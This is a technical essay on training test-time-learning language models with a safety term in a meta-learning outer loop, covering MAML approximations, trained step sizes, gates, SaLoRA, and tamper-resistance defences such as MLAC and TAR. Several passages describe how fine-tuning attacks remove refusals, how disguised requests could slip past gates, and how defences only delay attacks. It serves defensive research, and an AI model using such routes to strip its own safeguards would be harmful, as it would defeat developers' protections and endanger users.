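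It can still make the model safer by raising b. If b starts at 1.5 and c = −0.5, the same lesson brings b down toward 0.8 without crossing it, so the model stays safe for any number of steps. But a stronger lesson can still make the model unsafe. If the target is 2 instead of 1, b falls below 0.8 at the eighth step, whereas with c = 0 no target can move b.

The choice of safety loss also matters. A loss that is zero whenever b is at least 0.8 has a zero gradient throughout the first three steps at c = −0.5, so with a three-step horizon, even the exact gradient would not change c. A loss that keeps decreasing as b rises above 0.8 would provide a nonzero gradient before the requirement fails.

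### Whether first-order training shapes learning

Advocates of putting a safety term in the outer loop claim that it shapes how a model learns as well as what it says. The exact gradient supports this claim. The claim needs to be qualified for first-order training, because the first-order gradient contains no information about how to change the update.

The qualification is less severe in a large network than in the example. In a large network, almost every weight affects both the safety loss and the task gradient, so moving the starting weights also changes later updates, though the outer loop does not choose how they change. And because the outer loop simulates many different updates, the starting weights that do best under the shortcut will tend to lie in a broad region where the safety loss is low in every direction that updates usually take. A model in such a region is harder to make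 unsafe, which corresponds to a larger b in many directions at once.

A developer could check which kind of safety a model has by computing an update from the old starting weights and adding it, unchanged, to the new ones. If the result is about as safe as the new model after its own update, the protection comes mostly from where the new starting weights are. If it is clearly less safe, the outer loop has changed the updates themselves.

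Dropping the term barely changed MAML's accuracy when Finn and colleagues tested it on MiniImagenet, a small image-recognition benchmark. Models had to choose among five unfamiliar classes. With one example of each class, the exact method reached 48.7% accuracy and the shortcut 48.1%. With five examples of each, both reached about 63%. Ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning reached only 28.9% with one example and 49.8% with five. Nearly all of MAML's advantage over fine-tuning therefore came from taking the gradient at the updated weights.

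Finn and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that ReLU networks are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives may be close to zero. If that were true of the relevant derivatives in a language model, the shortcut would lose little, but exact training would also have little power to reshape updates. One reason to doubt this is that a network can be linear in its input and still multiply its weights together, as the three-number model does. That model's second derivative with respect to b and c is −2 at the start, and multiplying it by −0.1 gives the 0.2 that the shortcut missed.

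Nichol and colleagues offer a more precise explanation, and it depends on something that the safety objective lacks. Write g_1 and H_1 for the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the batch that the inner step uses, and g_2 and H_2 for those of the batch that the outer loop scores, all at the starting weights. To first order in the step size α,

exact gradient ≈ g_2 − αH_2g_1 − αH_1g_2,

shortcut ≈ g_2 − αH_2g_1.

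The sum H_2g_1 + H_1g_2 is the gradient of the inner product g_1·g_2, so the exact gradient pushes toward weights where learning from one batch helps on the other. The shortcut keeps only one of the two terms. In few-shot learning, both batches are random samples from the same task, so on average their order doesn't matter and the two terms are equal. The shortcut then pushes in the right direction, but half as hard. With k − 1 inner steps before the scored batch, the push relative to the ordinary gradient is 2(k − 1)α for the exact method and (k − 1)α for the shortcut, when αk is small.

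With a safety term, the inner batch is a document and the outer batch is a set of harmful requests. The batches are no longer interchangeable, so the two pieces, ∇²L_safe∇ℓ_u and ∇²ℓ_u∇L_safe, can differ in size and even in direction. The shortcut keeps the first, which describes how the safety loss curves, and drops the second, which describes how the update responds to the starting weights. In the three-number model, the entire contribution to c comes from the dropped piece.

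*Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) analyses a first-order method that takes its inner loss from source domains and its outer loss from target domains, and argues that it still encourages the gradients of the two losses to agree. The argument is stronger when training redraws the split between domains at random, as Li and colleagues do, because each domain is then used in both losses over time. It is weaker for the harmful requests in J, which are used only in the outer loss.

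The same algebra suggests a remedy that requires no second derivatives. In some of the simulations, the outer loop could take the inner step on the safety loss and score the result on the task. If the task loss and the inner loss are the same, the shortcut's gradient for this reversed simulation contains the missing term, to first order. Adding the gradients from the two kinds of simulation would then recover the full gradient of the inner product. This follows from the expansion and may fail at long horizons, where the expansion is poor.

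*A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that the first-order shortcut's bias is irreducible, so averaging over more simulated tasks makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove the bias. The near-tie on MiniImagenet is therefore weak evidence that a first-order safety term would work as well as an exact one.

### Penalties, constraints and worst cases

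In J, good task performance can offset unsafe behaviour. Suppose λ is 1 and a change to the update rule raises the safety loss by 5 in one simulated update out of a hundred. The average safety loss rises by only 0.05, so the change still lowers J if it reduces the average task loss by more than that, even though it leaves the model badly unsafe after some updates. With a larger λ, a bigger reduction in task loss is needed, but it can still offset the unsafe behaviour.

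*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a penalty of this kind with MAML, using simulated agents that had to learn new tasks while avoiding costly actions. In the environments tested, the agents failed to become both safe and successful. The paper used this comparison to support a rival method that doesn't change weights during use. Its agents also had to explore hazards in order to learn, which a language model reading a document does not. Still, the result suggests that adding a penalty to MAML isn't always enough.

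The outer loop can treat safety as a hard constraint, minimising the task loss subject to L_safe(θ′) ≤ ε, where ε is the highest safety loss the developer will accept. Better task performance then can't compensate for a safety loss above ε. The developer has to decide whether the limit applies to the average update or to each one. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and Sel, 2024) proves bounds on the violation averaged over tasks, which still allow a serious violation on a single task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers an agent that trains in simulation and then adapts to a new task in the real world. It requires that, with high probability, every policy (rule for choosing actions) the agent tries while adapting satisfies the constraint.

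Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee assumes that one policy is safe, with a margin to spare, on every possible task. The agent starts from such a policy and mixes in more rewarding ones as it gathers evidence about the task. For a language model that learns in use, the nearest equivalent is the starting model with its updates switched off. If that model is safe, a developer can always fall back on it, though it will have learned nothing from the text. Ni and Kamgarpour also draw the new task from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and they tested their method in a gridworld, a simple maze-like environment.

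*SafeAdapt* (2026) places the constraint on the inner loop instead. It certifies a region of policies that remain safe on an original task and keeps all later learning inside it. The guarantee does not ensure that the region contains a policy that performs well on the new task, and the experiments assume a known list of unsafe actions in each situation. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a developer would have to rely on a limit on the measured safety loss, which gives little assurance about prompts outside the test set.

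The strictest choice is a worst-case objective, which replaces the average safety loss with its maximum over the simulated updates. One training method, which Ni and Kamgarpour attribute to Xu and Zhu, finds the task with the largest violation at each iteration and follows the gradient for that task alone. In the earlier example, that gradient would come entirely from the one bad update in a hundred. However, a single unusual update can dominate training and hold back useful learning everywhere else. The maximum also covers only the updates the outer loop sampled.

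For language models, a penalty is the easiest of these to optimise. A developer can make it behave more like a constraint by raising its weight λ while simulated violations exceed the limit and lowering λ once they fall below it. I expect a mixture of an average over ordinary documents and a maximum over a smaller set of difficult ones to work best, but the reinforcement-learning results don't settle this.

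### Safety at the last step or at every step

When the horizon is longer than one step, the outer loop can score safety after every step or only after the last. Scoring only the last step can miss a failure in the middle. Take the three-number model with c = −0.5 again, and let the target be 1 for four steps and then −1 for a fifth. The value of b falls to 0.752 after the fourth step and recovers to 0.808 after the fifth. The model passes a safety check at the end, although it was unsafe after the fourth step and may have answered a user then.

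A deployed model that learns as it reads can receive a harmful request at any time, so scoring safety at every step fits its use better. The outer loss of TTT-E2E already averages the prediction loss over the sequence of weights, so a developer could add L_safe(W_t) to each term. The μ term then becomes the entry for t = 0, with its own coefficient. Averaging over steps can again hide a brief failure, which taking the maximum would avoid. Xu and Zhu's *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* requires the constraint to hold at every step of adaptation.

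First-order methods also differ on this point. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) contrasts first-order MAML, which takes its gradient at the final weights, with Reptile, a method from Nichol and colleagues that approximates the gradient of the loss along the whole inner path. Reptile runs the inner loop and then moves the starting weights partway toward the final weights. It is very simple, but it has no separate outer loss, so safety can enter only if the inner steps include refusal lessons, which is a different objective from J.

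Scoring every step does not extend the simulated horizon. In the table, at c = −0.5, it passes the first three steps just as the final check does, and under either method failures remain possible after the simulated steps end. Task performance can keep improving beyond the training horizon. Finn and colleagues found this with a model trained for a single inner step on sine waves and then given more steps. Those extra steps were still reducing the task loss, but steps that reduce the task loss need not keep the safety loss low.

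### What exact gradients cost

For the 88 million updating weights in the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, the full Hessian would have nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ entries, far too many to build. The outer loop needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector, which standard software can compute with an additional backward pass through the network. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026) still treats this double backpropagation as computationally demanding and stops the gradient at the inner update to avoid it. For Finn and colleagues' small image networks, omitting the additional pass made the computation about 33% faster.

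Memory is the harder problem at long horizons. Working backward through the inner loop requires the weights from every step. For 88 million weights and 128 steps, that is about 11 billion numbers, or 22.5 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting activations. Tandon and colleagues report that storing every version uses too much memory, so they save only some of the intermediate states and recompute the others during the backward pass, which is called gradient checkpointing. The amount of checkpointing grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which slows training even though the arithmetic per token stays constant.

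Despite the slowdown at 8K tokens, their method trains 1.2 times faster than full attention at 128K, where full attention itself takes a lot of compute. Part of the slowdown comes from software, because the fast attention code they would normally use does not support gradients of gradients. They think custom code could remove much of it.

The first-order approximation avoids nearly all of this. It needs the starting and current weights, and its memory use doesn't grow with the horizon. It still has to run the inner steps one after another.

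Some trainable parts affect the outcome only through the update, as c does in the three-number model, so they get no gradient if the outer loop treats the update as a constant. One example is the scorer in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), which is trained to decide how much each practice example counts in the inner loss.

Adding a safety term takes comparatively little extra compute if the outer loop already computes exact gradients for the task. The gradients of L_task and λL_safe at the updated weights add up to a single vector, so one backward pass through the inner loop handles both. The extra compute goes to running the safety prompts. Scoring safety at all 128 steps takes 128 rounds of prompts for each simulated text. A developer who wants the average over steps can instead score one randomly chosen step per text, which gives the right average over many texts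 with a small fraction of the compute. Finding the worst step still requires checking all of them.

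## Which parts of the update rule can be trained

The objective J can train any number that affects the weights after an update, and the starting weights are only one choice. A more general inner step is

W_t = W_(t−1) − α ⊙ m(x_t) ⊙ ∇ℓ_φ(W_(t−1)),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Here α holds a separate step size for every weight, m(x_t) is a gate that depends on the current input, and φ stands for adjustable numbers inside the inner loss. TTT-E2E trains only W_0, and its designers fixed the rest by hand. Other researchers have trained the remaining parts, but to improve accuracy or preserve old skills. None of the outer loops below included a safety loss, so applying their results to safety is an extrapolation.

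The parts also differ in when they protect a model. Every copy of the model includes the starting weights. Step sizes protect the model only while it is updated with the developer's rule, and someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them with a different one.

### Starting weights

Recent evidence from simulated control supports training the starting weights for later updates. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) takes an agent that has learned from recorded behaviour to reach many different goals, and updates it on more of that data when it receives a particular goal. The method needs no outer loop, but the paper suggests that meta-learning could make the updates more efficient. *Meta-GC-TTT*, a 2026 conference paper, adds an outer loop that samples situations and goals from the recorded data, runs the update, and adjusts the starting weights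 to improve performance after the update. On a set of navigation tasks, adaptation became three to five times as efficient. The agent also did better before any update, much as TTT-E2E did on the first tokens of a text.

With a safety loss, the outer loop could search for starting weights that keep refusals intact through ordinary updates after deployment. But starting weights don't limit how much later updates can change the model. *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Javed and White, 2019) tested small networks that learned one image class after another. When every layer kept learning, training the starting weights did not prevent the networks from forgetting earlier classes.

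### A step size for every weight

*Meta-SGD* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) trains the starting weights together with a step size for each weight, so the outer loop sets the direction of the update as well as its length. For safety, the outer loop could learn smaller step sizes for the weights that refusals depend on.

The signal for doing this is simple. After one inner step, the derivative of the safety loss with respect to the step size of weight i is

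∂L_safe(θ′)/∂α_i = −[∇L_safe(θ′)]_i · [∇ℓ_u(θ)]_i.

This is the inner product from the earlier sections, taken one weight at a time. If the lesson moves a weight in a direction that raises the safety loss, the outer loop shrinks that weight's step size. The formula contains no second derivatives, so even a first-order outer loop can train step sizes, as long as it doesn't treat the whole update as a constant.

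In the three-number model with c = −0.5, the lesson lowers b, and safety requires b to stay at or above 0.8. The outer loop would therefore reduce the step size for b, down to zero if the task loss allowed it. With a step size of zero, no lesson could move b, however long. The model would still learn by changing a, and its error after four steps would be −0.98 instead of −0.88.

All lessons use the same step sizes, but different lessons can push a step size in opposite directions. If the target were −2 instead of 1, the lesson would raise b, and the outer loop would increase the step size. Over many lessons, the two signals could cancel. The problem is smaller near a minimum of the safety loss, where moving a weight in either direction raises that loss. If we ignore interactions between weights, the derivative of the safety loss with respect to the step size α_i is about h_i·α_i·g_i² there,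 where h_i is the curvature of the safety loss and g_i is the lesson's gradient. This is positive for every lesson that moves the weight, so all such lessons push the step size down.

*La-MAML* (Gupta, Yadav and Paull, 2020) tested trained step sizes on image classifiers that learn a series of tasks. The classifier keeps a small buffer of old examples. It takes trial steps on new data, and the outer loop measures the loss on a mixture of new and buffered examples. The outer loop first adjusts the step sizes and then uses them to change the weights permanently. Any negative step size is treated as zero, so the weights it applies to do not change.

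One experiment split the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image set into 20 tasks, with a buffer of 200 images and up to ten passes through each task. With a single fixed step size, the outer loop reached a final accuracy of 65.4%, and accuracy on each task had dropped by an average of 14.0 points since the classifier learned it. With trained step sizes, final accuracy was 70.1% and the average drop was 9.4 points. Replaying old examples without an outer loop gave 59.7% and 16.5 points. When the classifier saw each image only once, trained step sizes raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.2% but barely changed forgetting (9.0 points, against 9.5 with the fixed step size). Most of that gain therefore came from learning the new tasks better, which would not help preserve refusals.

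*Reproducibility Report* (2021), an independent check of La-MAML, also found that the trained step sizes and the order of the updates each contributed to the result. Replacing both with Meta-SGD's simultaneous updates lowered accuracy.

La-MAML runs its outer loop while the model is in use. A developer could do the same with a buffer of harmful requests and refusals, so that the step sizes could adapt to lessons nobody simulated before release. Every deployed copy would then have to run an outer loop, though in some cases it might not have to run all the time. Gupta and colleagues found that early in training the trial steps made the network forget old tasks, but later the network had become resistant to this forgetting.

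Training step sizes works well in the three-number model because the model can learn the lesson with little change to b. If a language model needs the same weights to learn from a document and to refuse a request, reducing their step sizes protects the refusal only by preventing the learning.

### Weights that never change

A step size of zero freezes a weight, so a developer can also divide the model into a part that stays frozen in the inner loop and a part that learns, and use the outer loop to train both. In Javed and White's method, OML, six layers turn the image into a list of features, and two more predict the class from those features. The outer loop trains all eight layers, but the inner loop changes only the last two. In each simulation, the inner loop learns from examples in the order a continual learner would meet them, and the outer loop then tests the updated model on a broader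 sample of the data.

The test data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The networks had to learn, one after another, 50 characters that were not in meta-training. The table gives their accuracy on new images of all 50 characters after they had learned the last one.

| How the network learned the characters | All layers learn | Frozen layers from ordinary pre-training | Frozen layers from OML |
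|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, with plain gradient steps | 4.6% | 21.2% | 64.7% |
| In sequence, with EWC | 5.1% | 18.7% | 64.4% |
| In sequence, with MER | 54.9% | 62.8% | 76.0% |
| In shuffled order | 54.0% | 54.3% | 75.1% |

EWC is a hand-designed penalty on changes to weights that seem important for old tasks, and MER repeatedly trains on stored examples. The networks in the first column had also been trained in the ordinary way on the other characters. Freezing layers helped a little, but most of the improvement in the first row came from training the frozen layers for the kind of learning that would follow. Adding EWC gave no further improvement.

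OML's frozen layers had sparse activations. An average image activated 3.8% of their units, compared with 38% after ordinary pre-training, and every unit responded to some image. Two characters therefore shared few active units, so training on one changed few of the weights that the other used.

For a language model, the equivalent would be frozen layers that keep harmful requests away from the features that documents change. This requires more than freezing the weights that currently produce refusals. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, keeps each original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product BA of two much smaller trainable matrices. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts and their safe replies from the internal activations of Llama-2-chat-7B. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers lost more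 than 10% of their accuracy at each layer. The original weights had not changed, but the added matrices had altered the activations that refusals depend on.

### Gates that depend on the input

A frozen weight stays fixed for every lesson, whereas a gate can open or close depending on the input. *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) adds gates to OML in a method called ANML. A second network, the gating network, takes the image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the main network multiplies its features by those numbers before the last layer. The outer loop trains both networks, but the gating network stays frozen during the inner loop.

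The gate affects both the answer and the learning. Let z(x) be the list of gated features for input x. If only the last layer learns, a lesson on x with error e changes an output at another input x′ by exactly

−η e z(x)·z(x′).

When the gate closes a feature, the feature doesn't contribute to the output, and the current training example doesn't change its weights. Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling only learning would not be enough, because a network that stored chess and cycling in separate places could still fail at both if the two parts sent commands to the muscles at the same time.

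In the longest test, ANML learned 600 new Omniglot characters in sequence, with 15 images of each and one gradient step per image, or 9,000 steps in all. It then recognised 63.8% of new images. OML recognised 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer learned. ANML reached 71% when the images came in shuffled order, where forgetting was not an issue, so it had lost only about a tenth of what it could have learned in the sequential test. Yet each simulation in the outer loop had covered only 20 steps on a single character, followed by a test on that character and on 64 images drawn from all the training characters.

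This is encouraging for safety training, which will also have to simulate much shorter horizons than the model will encounter in deployment. But the conditions were generous. The later characters resembled those in training, only one layer changed, and Beaulieu and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each sequence length.

To protect refusals, such a gate could send documents and harmful requests through different features. If only the last layer learned, and z(x)·z(x′) were zero for every document x and harmful request x′, no number of lessons would change the refusals. But the gating network has to recognise a harmful request to separate it. A request disguised as an ordinary question could pass through the features that documents had changed, and the gate would not protect the model's refusal of it.

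The forgetting gate in Titans, which erases part of the memory at every step, controls how long a lesson lasts. A developer could adapt it so that the updated weights drift back toward W_0 instead of toward zero:

W_t = W_0 + (1 − γ)(W_(t−1) − W_0) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1)).

If no gradient is longer than G, the weights can never move farther than ηG/γ from where they started. With γ = 0.1, this limit equals ten of the largest possible steps, even after a million tokens. A forgetting gate could therefore protect the model for any number of tokens, provided that the model is safe everywhere within that distance. An input-dependent gate weakens this guarantee, because some texts may bring γ close to zero. Setting a minimum for γ by hand would restore it, but would also make the model forget useful material faster.

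### The inner loss and its targets

The outer loop can also train what a lesson teaches. Tandon and colleagues describe a family of earlier TTT layers in which each layer has its own inner loss,

ℓ(W) = ‖g(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖².

Here x is the layer's input, g is a small network with weights W, and the outer loop trains the matrices θ_K and θ_V. The layer learns to produce the target θ_V x when it receives the key θ_K x. Training these matrices determines both what the layer stores and which later inputs retrieve it. With a safety term, the outer loop could produce keys for ordinary text that have little in common with the keys for harmful requests. For a passage that teaches something dangerous, it could also make the target equal to the layer's present output, so the error would be zero and the layer would learn nothing.

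A simple fixed loss can work better than learned targets. Among models with 760 million parameters, one without updates had a loss of 2.827, and TTT layers of this kind reduced it to about 2.819. When Tandon and colleagues replaced the separate losses with ordinary next-token prediction, the loss fell to 2.806.

TTT-NTP, the June 2026 method of Ouyang and colleagues, keeps a separate target for each layer but constrains it to be the model's own internal state at the next token, multiplied by a matrix that the outer loop trains and then freezes. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, they compared this target with three others, each assembled by a small trained filter from several neighbouring positions. On a long-context test at 16,000 tokens, the next-state target scored 82.4 and the three filtered targets scored between 68.9 and 73.3. All versions had the same data, compute and update mechanism,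 so the difference came from the target.

The effect of the target also depends on the rest of the update. During training, TTT-NTP writes to a weight matrix by adding vzᵀ for each token, where z is the key and v the target. In use, it instead solves a regression over up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt, with a penalty on large changes. Llama-3.1-8B had an average score of 55.8 without any update. The score fell to 12.6 when Ouyang and colleagues used the training version in a single write at the end of the prompt, whereas the regression raised it from 55.8 to 59.7.

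This matters for anyone who adds a safety loss to such a method, because the outer loop would score a different update from the one used in deployment. Suppose the outer loop learned to set v to zero for dangerous passages. In training, vzᵀ would then be zero, and the model would store nothing. In deployment, the regression would have zero as its target and would push the layer's existing output for that key toward zero. If refusals depended on that output, the safeguard could damage them even though it worked in training.

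Another option is to put safety into the inner loss itself. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) takes gradient steps on a safety objective while the model is in use, although it has no outer loop and doesn't change the weights. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. An automatic moderation service scores the model's reply in 13 categories of harm, and the method aims to lower the highest score. At each step, it tries small random changes to the embeddings, estimates which direction lowers that score, and moves the embeddings that way. It stops when the score falls below 0.1 or after ten steps. The changes are so small that each new embedding is still closest to its original token.

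On 2,000 adversarially written harmful prompts, the service flagged 218 replies from Llama 3.1-8B before the procedure and none afterward. For Gemma 3-1B, the smallest of the five models, the number fell only from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that this model's safety training may be too limited for nearby embeddings to produce a harmless reply. The results are less impressive than they look because the method optimises scores from the same service used to evaluate it. A separate judge could show whether the replies had become safer or only harder for that service to flag. The procedure took roughly 10 to 30 seconds per prompt for most of the models.

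A model that updates its weights could similarly include a safety term in its inner loss, ℓ_u + βL_safe, so that at each step it learns from the document and rehearses some refusals. The outer loop could train β or choose which refusals to rehearse. Rehearsal can correct damage that nobody predicted, because it measures the model's current behaviour. But it adds computation to every update and corrects only damage that the rehearsed prompts reveal.

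### Learned optimisers and self-written lessons

The most flexible choice is to replace the gradient step with a trained function,

W_t = W_(t−1) + F_φ(∇ℓ(W_(t−1)), s_t),

where F_φ is a small neural network and s_t is a record of earlier steps. Trained step sizes are the special case in which F_φ multiplies each gradient by a fixed negative number. A general F_φ could combine all the protections above, for instance by making small changes to most weights and none to weights whose recent gradients resemble those of a harmful lesson. Javed and White suggest using their objective to train a learning rule, but they did not try it.

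A neural network that produces updates is hard to check because it is so flexible. A developer cannot list the weights that will never change, as they could with trained step sizes, and the network's behaviour on unfamiliar gradients is uncertain.

When a model writes its own training data, people can read part of the update. With SEAL, a developer could also test each updated model on harmful requests and reward only the self-written notes that leave its refusals intact. The safety score from this test would not need a gradient, so it could come from a human reviewer or a separate grading model. The model might learn to leave dangerous details out of its notes or to add examples of refusals.

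However, a reviewer cannot reliably judge the notes' effect by reading them. The small models with different weights but identical answers showed that a harmless lesson can change an unrelated refusal, and a reviewer who saw only the lesson would have no reason to reject it.

### Keeping knowledge and keeping a refusal

The objective J closely resembles that of OML and ANML. Their outer loops score the updated network on the new class and a sample of other classes, and J replaces that sample with harmful requests. The continual-learning results are therefore relevant, but a refusal is harder to protect than a remembered character.

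A new character doesn't contradict an old one, so a large enough network can learn both. But some of the text a language model learns from will contradict its refusals. If a document quotes an assistant helping with a harmful request, imitating that assistant improves next-token prediction. An update rule can't make the model learn that pattern fully and still refuse such requests unless the model also learns to tell quoted conversations from real ones. Otherwise, the rule has to make the model learn less of the pattern.

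A model can also stop refusing without losing any knowledge. It can usually produce either a refusal or a harmful answer, and its behaviour depends on which scores higher. Suppose these are the only two options and the refusal's raw output score is 2 points higher. The model then refuses with a probability of 88%. If an update shifts the difference by 3 points in favour of the harmful answer, that probability falls to 27%.

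Tests of general knowledge can easily miss such a shift. Ouyang and colleagues report that average scores on common-sense and knowledge tests changed by less than one point in all four of their models. They tested the models after the outer loop's training, and the comparison did not include refusals. These results are good evidence that the training preserved general ability, but they don't show whether an update on a particular prompt weakens safety.

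Refusals also need to be preserved more reliably than knowledge. ANML's 63.8% was an excellent result for 600 characters learned in sequence, but a model that kept 63.8% of its refusals would be unsafe to release, especially since a user can rephrase a request until one version works. An outer loop that preserves refusals therefore has more reason to use the worst-case objectives of the previous section than one that preserves knowledge.

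### Restrictions designed by hand

Several methods restrict fine-tuning without simulating any updates. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024) treat the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model as a guide to the directions that safety training used. They then project the LoRA updates of selected layers onto those directions. They report that the model remained about as safe as the original after fine-tuning on purely malicious data.

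Li and colleagues criticise Safe LoRA because it depends on well-chosen settings and needs the base model, which a user may not have. Their own method, SaLoRA, uses about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies. For each layer it records the outputs that these produce and finds their main directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces the LoRA update BA with

(I − UUᵀ)BA.

The extra factor removes the part of the update's output that lies along those directions. The factor stays fixed during fine-tuning, while A and B are trained as usual, starting from values chosen for the new task. In the paper's experiments, SaLoRA preserved safety better than other forms of LoRA and performed about as well or better on the new tasks.

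SaLoRA protects certain features, but fine-tuning can still change whether the model refuses. Suppose a layer represents a harmful request as (1, 0), and SaLoRA protects the first entry. Fine-tuning can still change the representation to (1, 5). A later layer that uses only the first entry will behave as before, but one that subtracts the second entry from the first will compute −4 instead of 1. An outer loop that measures the final answer would detect any resulting change in refusal, at least for the requests it tests.

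*CSULoRA* (2026) also compares the chat model with its base, but it keeps the fully aligned part of each update and gradually reduces the rest instead of removing it. An outer loop could learn how much to reduce from the measured effect on safety and on the new task.

The best evidence that meta-learning can beat a hand-designed restriction is the OML experiment, where accuracy was 5.1% with EWC and 64.7% with layers that were meta-trained and then frozen. That experiment tested knowledge in small image networks. In language models, the next-token loss in TTT-E2E and the constrained target in TTT-NTP both did better than more elaborate learned targets, so training more of the update rule does not always help.

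SaLoRA's hand-designed projection has the advantage of applying to every update, including one from data that nobody anticipated, whereas trained step sizes and gates reflect the lessons that the outer loop simulated. A designer could combine the two by keeping the projection fixed and training the step sizes within it. The outer loop could then search for updates that preserve refusals in practice, while the projection would still prevent unfamiliar lessons from changing the weights along the protected directions. No one appears to have tested this combination, or to have compared SaLoRA with an outer loop that has a safety loss, using the same model and data for both.

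## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Researchers have built outer loops with a safety loss, but mainly to defend against a different threat, which is deliberate fine-tuning attacks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and a few gradient steps can be enough to remove its refusals. Several groups have simulated such attacks in an outer loop and trained the starting weights so that the attacks fail. Their goal is tamper resistance, meaning that a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. The attacker also chooses the update rule, so the starting weights have to provide all the protection. This is harder than keeping a model safe under its developer's own update rule, and research on it has produced most of the evidence on whether an outer loop can preserve safety at all.

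### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a released model to be no better a starting point for a harmful task than random weights. They measured its advantage as

E(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n)),

where D_n is a set of n training examples, f is a fine-tuning procedure, M is performance afterward and θ_r is a set of random weights. The attacker may search over procedures, with the same search budget for both models. The defence succeeds completely if E is zero or less.

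Their method is called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. In each outer step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for K steps, which gives the weights θ_1 to θ_K. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to lower

ℓ_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ_k ℓ_harmful(θ_k).

The minus sign makes the objective favour starting weights that leave the attacker with a high loss after fine-tuning. MLAC also trains the attacker's step size and output layer to lower the loss on the harmful task, so the simulated attacks stay strong as the defence improves.

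When there are only two classes, a model with a high loss can still be useful to an attacker. If the model always gives the wrong label, the attacker can recover every right answer by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the attacker's output before computing the loss.

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The model was meant to stay able to identify a person's profession without being able to learn to identify their gender. Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 outer steps, they gave the attacker 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings and repeated this search six times. The attacked model did about as well on the gender task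 as a model with random weights at every dataset size, and it could still learn to classify professions.

The protection depended heavily on the number of simulated steps, K. Removing gender information from the starting weights alone (K = 0) had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. With K = 16, performance on the gender task stayed near that of random weights, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. This was early evidence that protection can last for more steps than were simulated, but the model was tiny, the harmful task was a single yes-or-no question, and the attacker's data came from the same collection as the data used in the simulations.

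### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues extended the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), can protect either the model's refusals or the removal of hazardous knowledge. The steps are clearest when TAR is used to protect knowledge removal.

Training begins with a safeguard that does not need to resist tampering. To suppress hazardous knowledge, one loss pushes the model's internal activations on dangerous text toward fixed random vectors, while a second loss preserves next-token prediction on other text.

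The outer loop then repeats the following cycle 750 times. It samples a simulated attack and runs it for 64 gradient steps from the current weights. At points along the attack, it measures a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on hazardous text that the attack did not train on. It also computes a retain loss at the starting weights, which combines next-token loss on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the activations away from those of the initially safeguarded model. Finally, it changes the starting weights to lower

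λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ).

Running the attacks takes most of the computation, since 750 runs of 64 steps amount to 48,000 simulated steps on an 8-billion-parameter model. Tamirisa and colleagues save some computation by treating every intermediate point of a run as the end of a shorter attack, and score only some of these points, for example every fourth. They use first-order gradients throughout.

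The first term is the λ term of the objective J from earlier, with the update made on hostile data. TAR has no counterpart to the task loss after the update, so it doesn't train the model to learn well from harmless data. It also has no μ term for safety at the starting weights and relies on the initial safeguard instead. An experiment that removed each stage in turn shows how much this matters. It used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where random guessing scores 25% and a lower score means the safeguard is working.

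| Training | Accuracy before attack | Average accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Outer loop only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The outer loop provided nearly all of the resistance. Without the initial safeguard, however, it produced a model that had more knowledge before an attack than after one. The μ term in J is meant to prevent this failure.

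### Why maximising entropy worked better

MLAC maximises the attacker's cross-entropy loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on their larger model, the outer loop learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack. The loss at later steps stayed low, so the defence only delayed the attack.

They then maximised the entropy of the model's predictions instead. For a distribution that gives token i the probability p_i, the entropy is

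H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i.

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. By the end of outer-loop training, the entropy loss kept the attacker's cross-entropy high throughout the 64-step attack.

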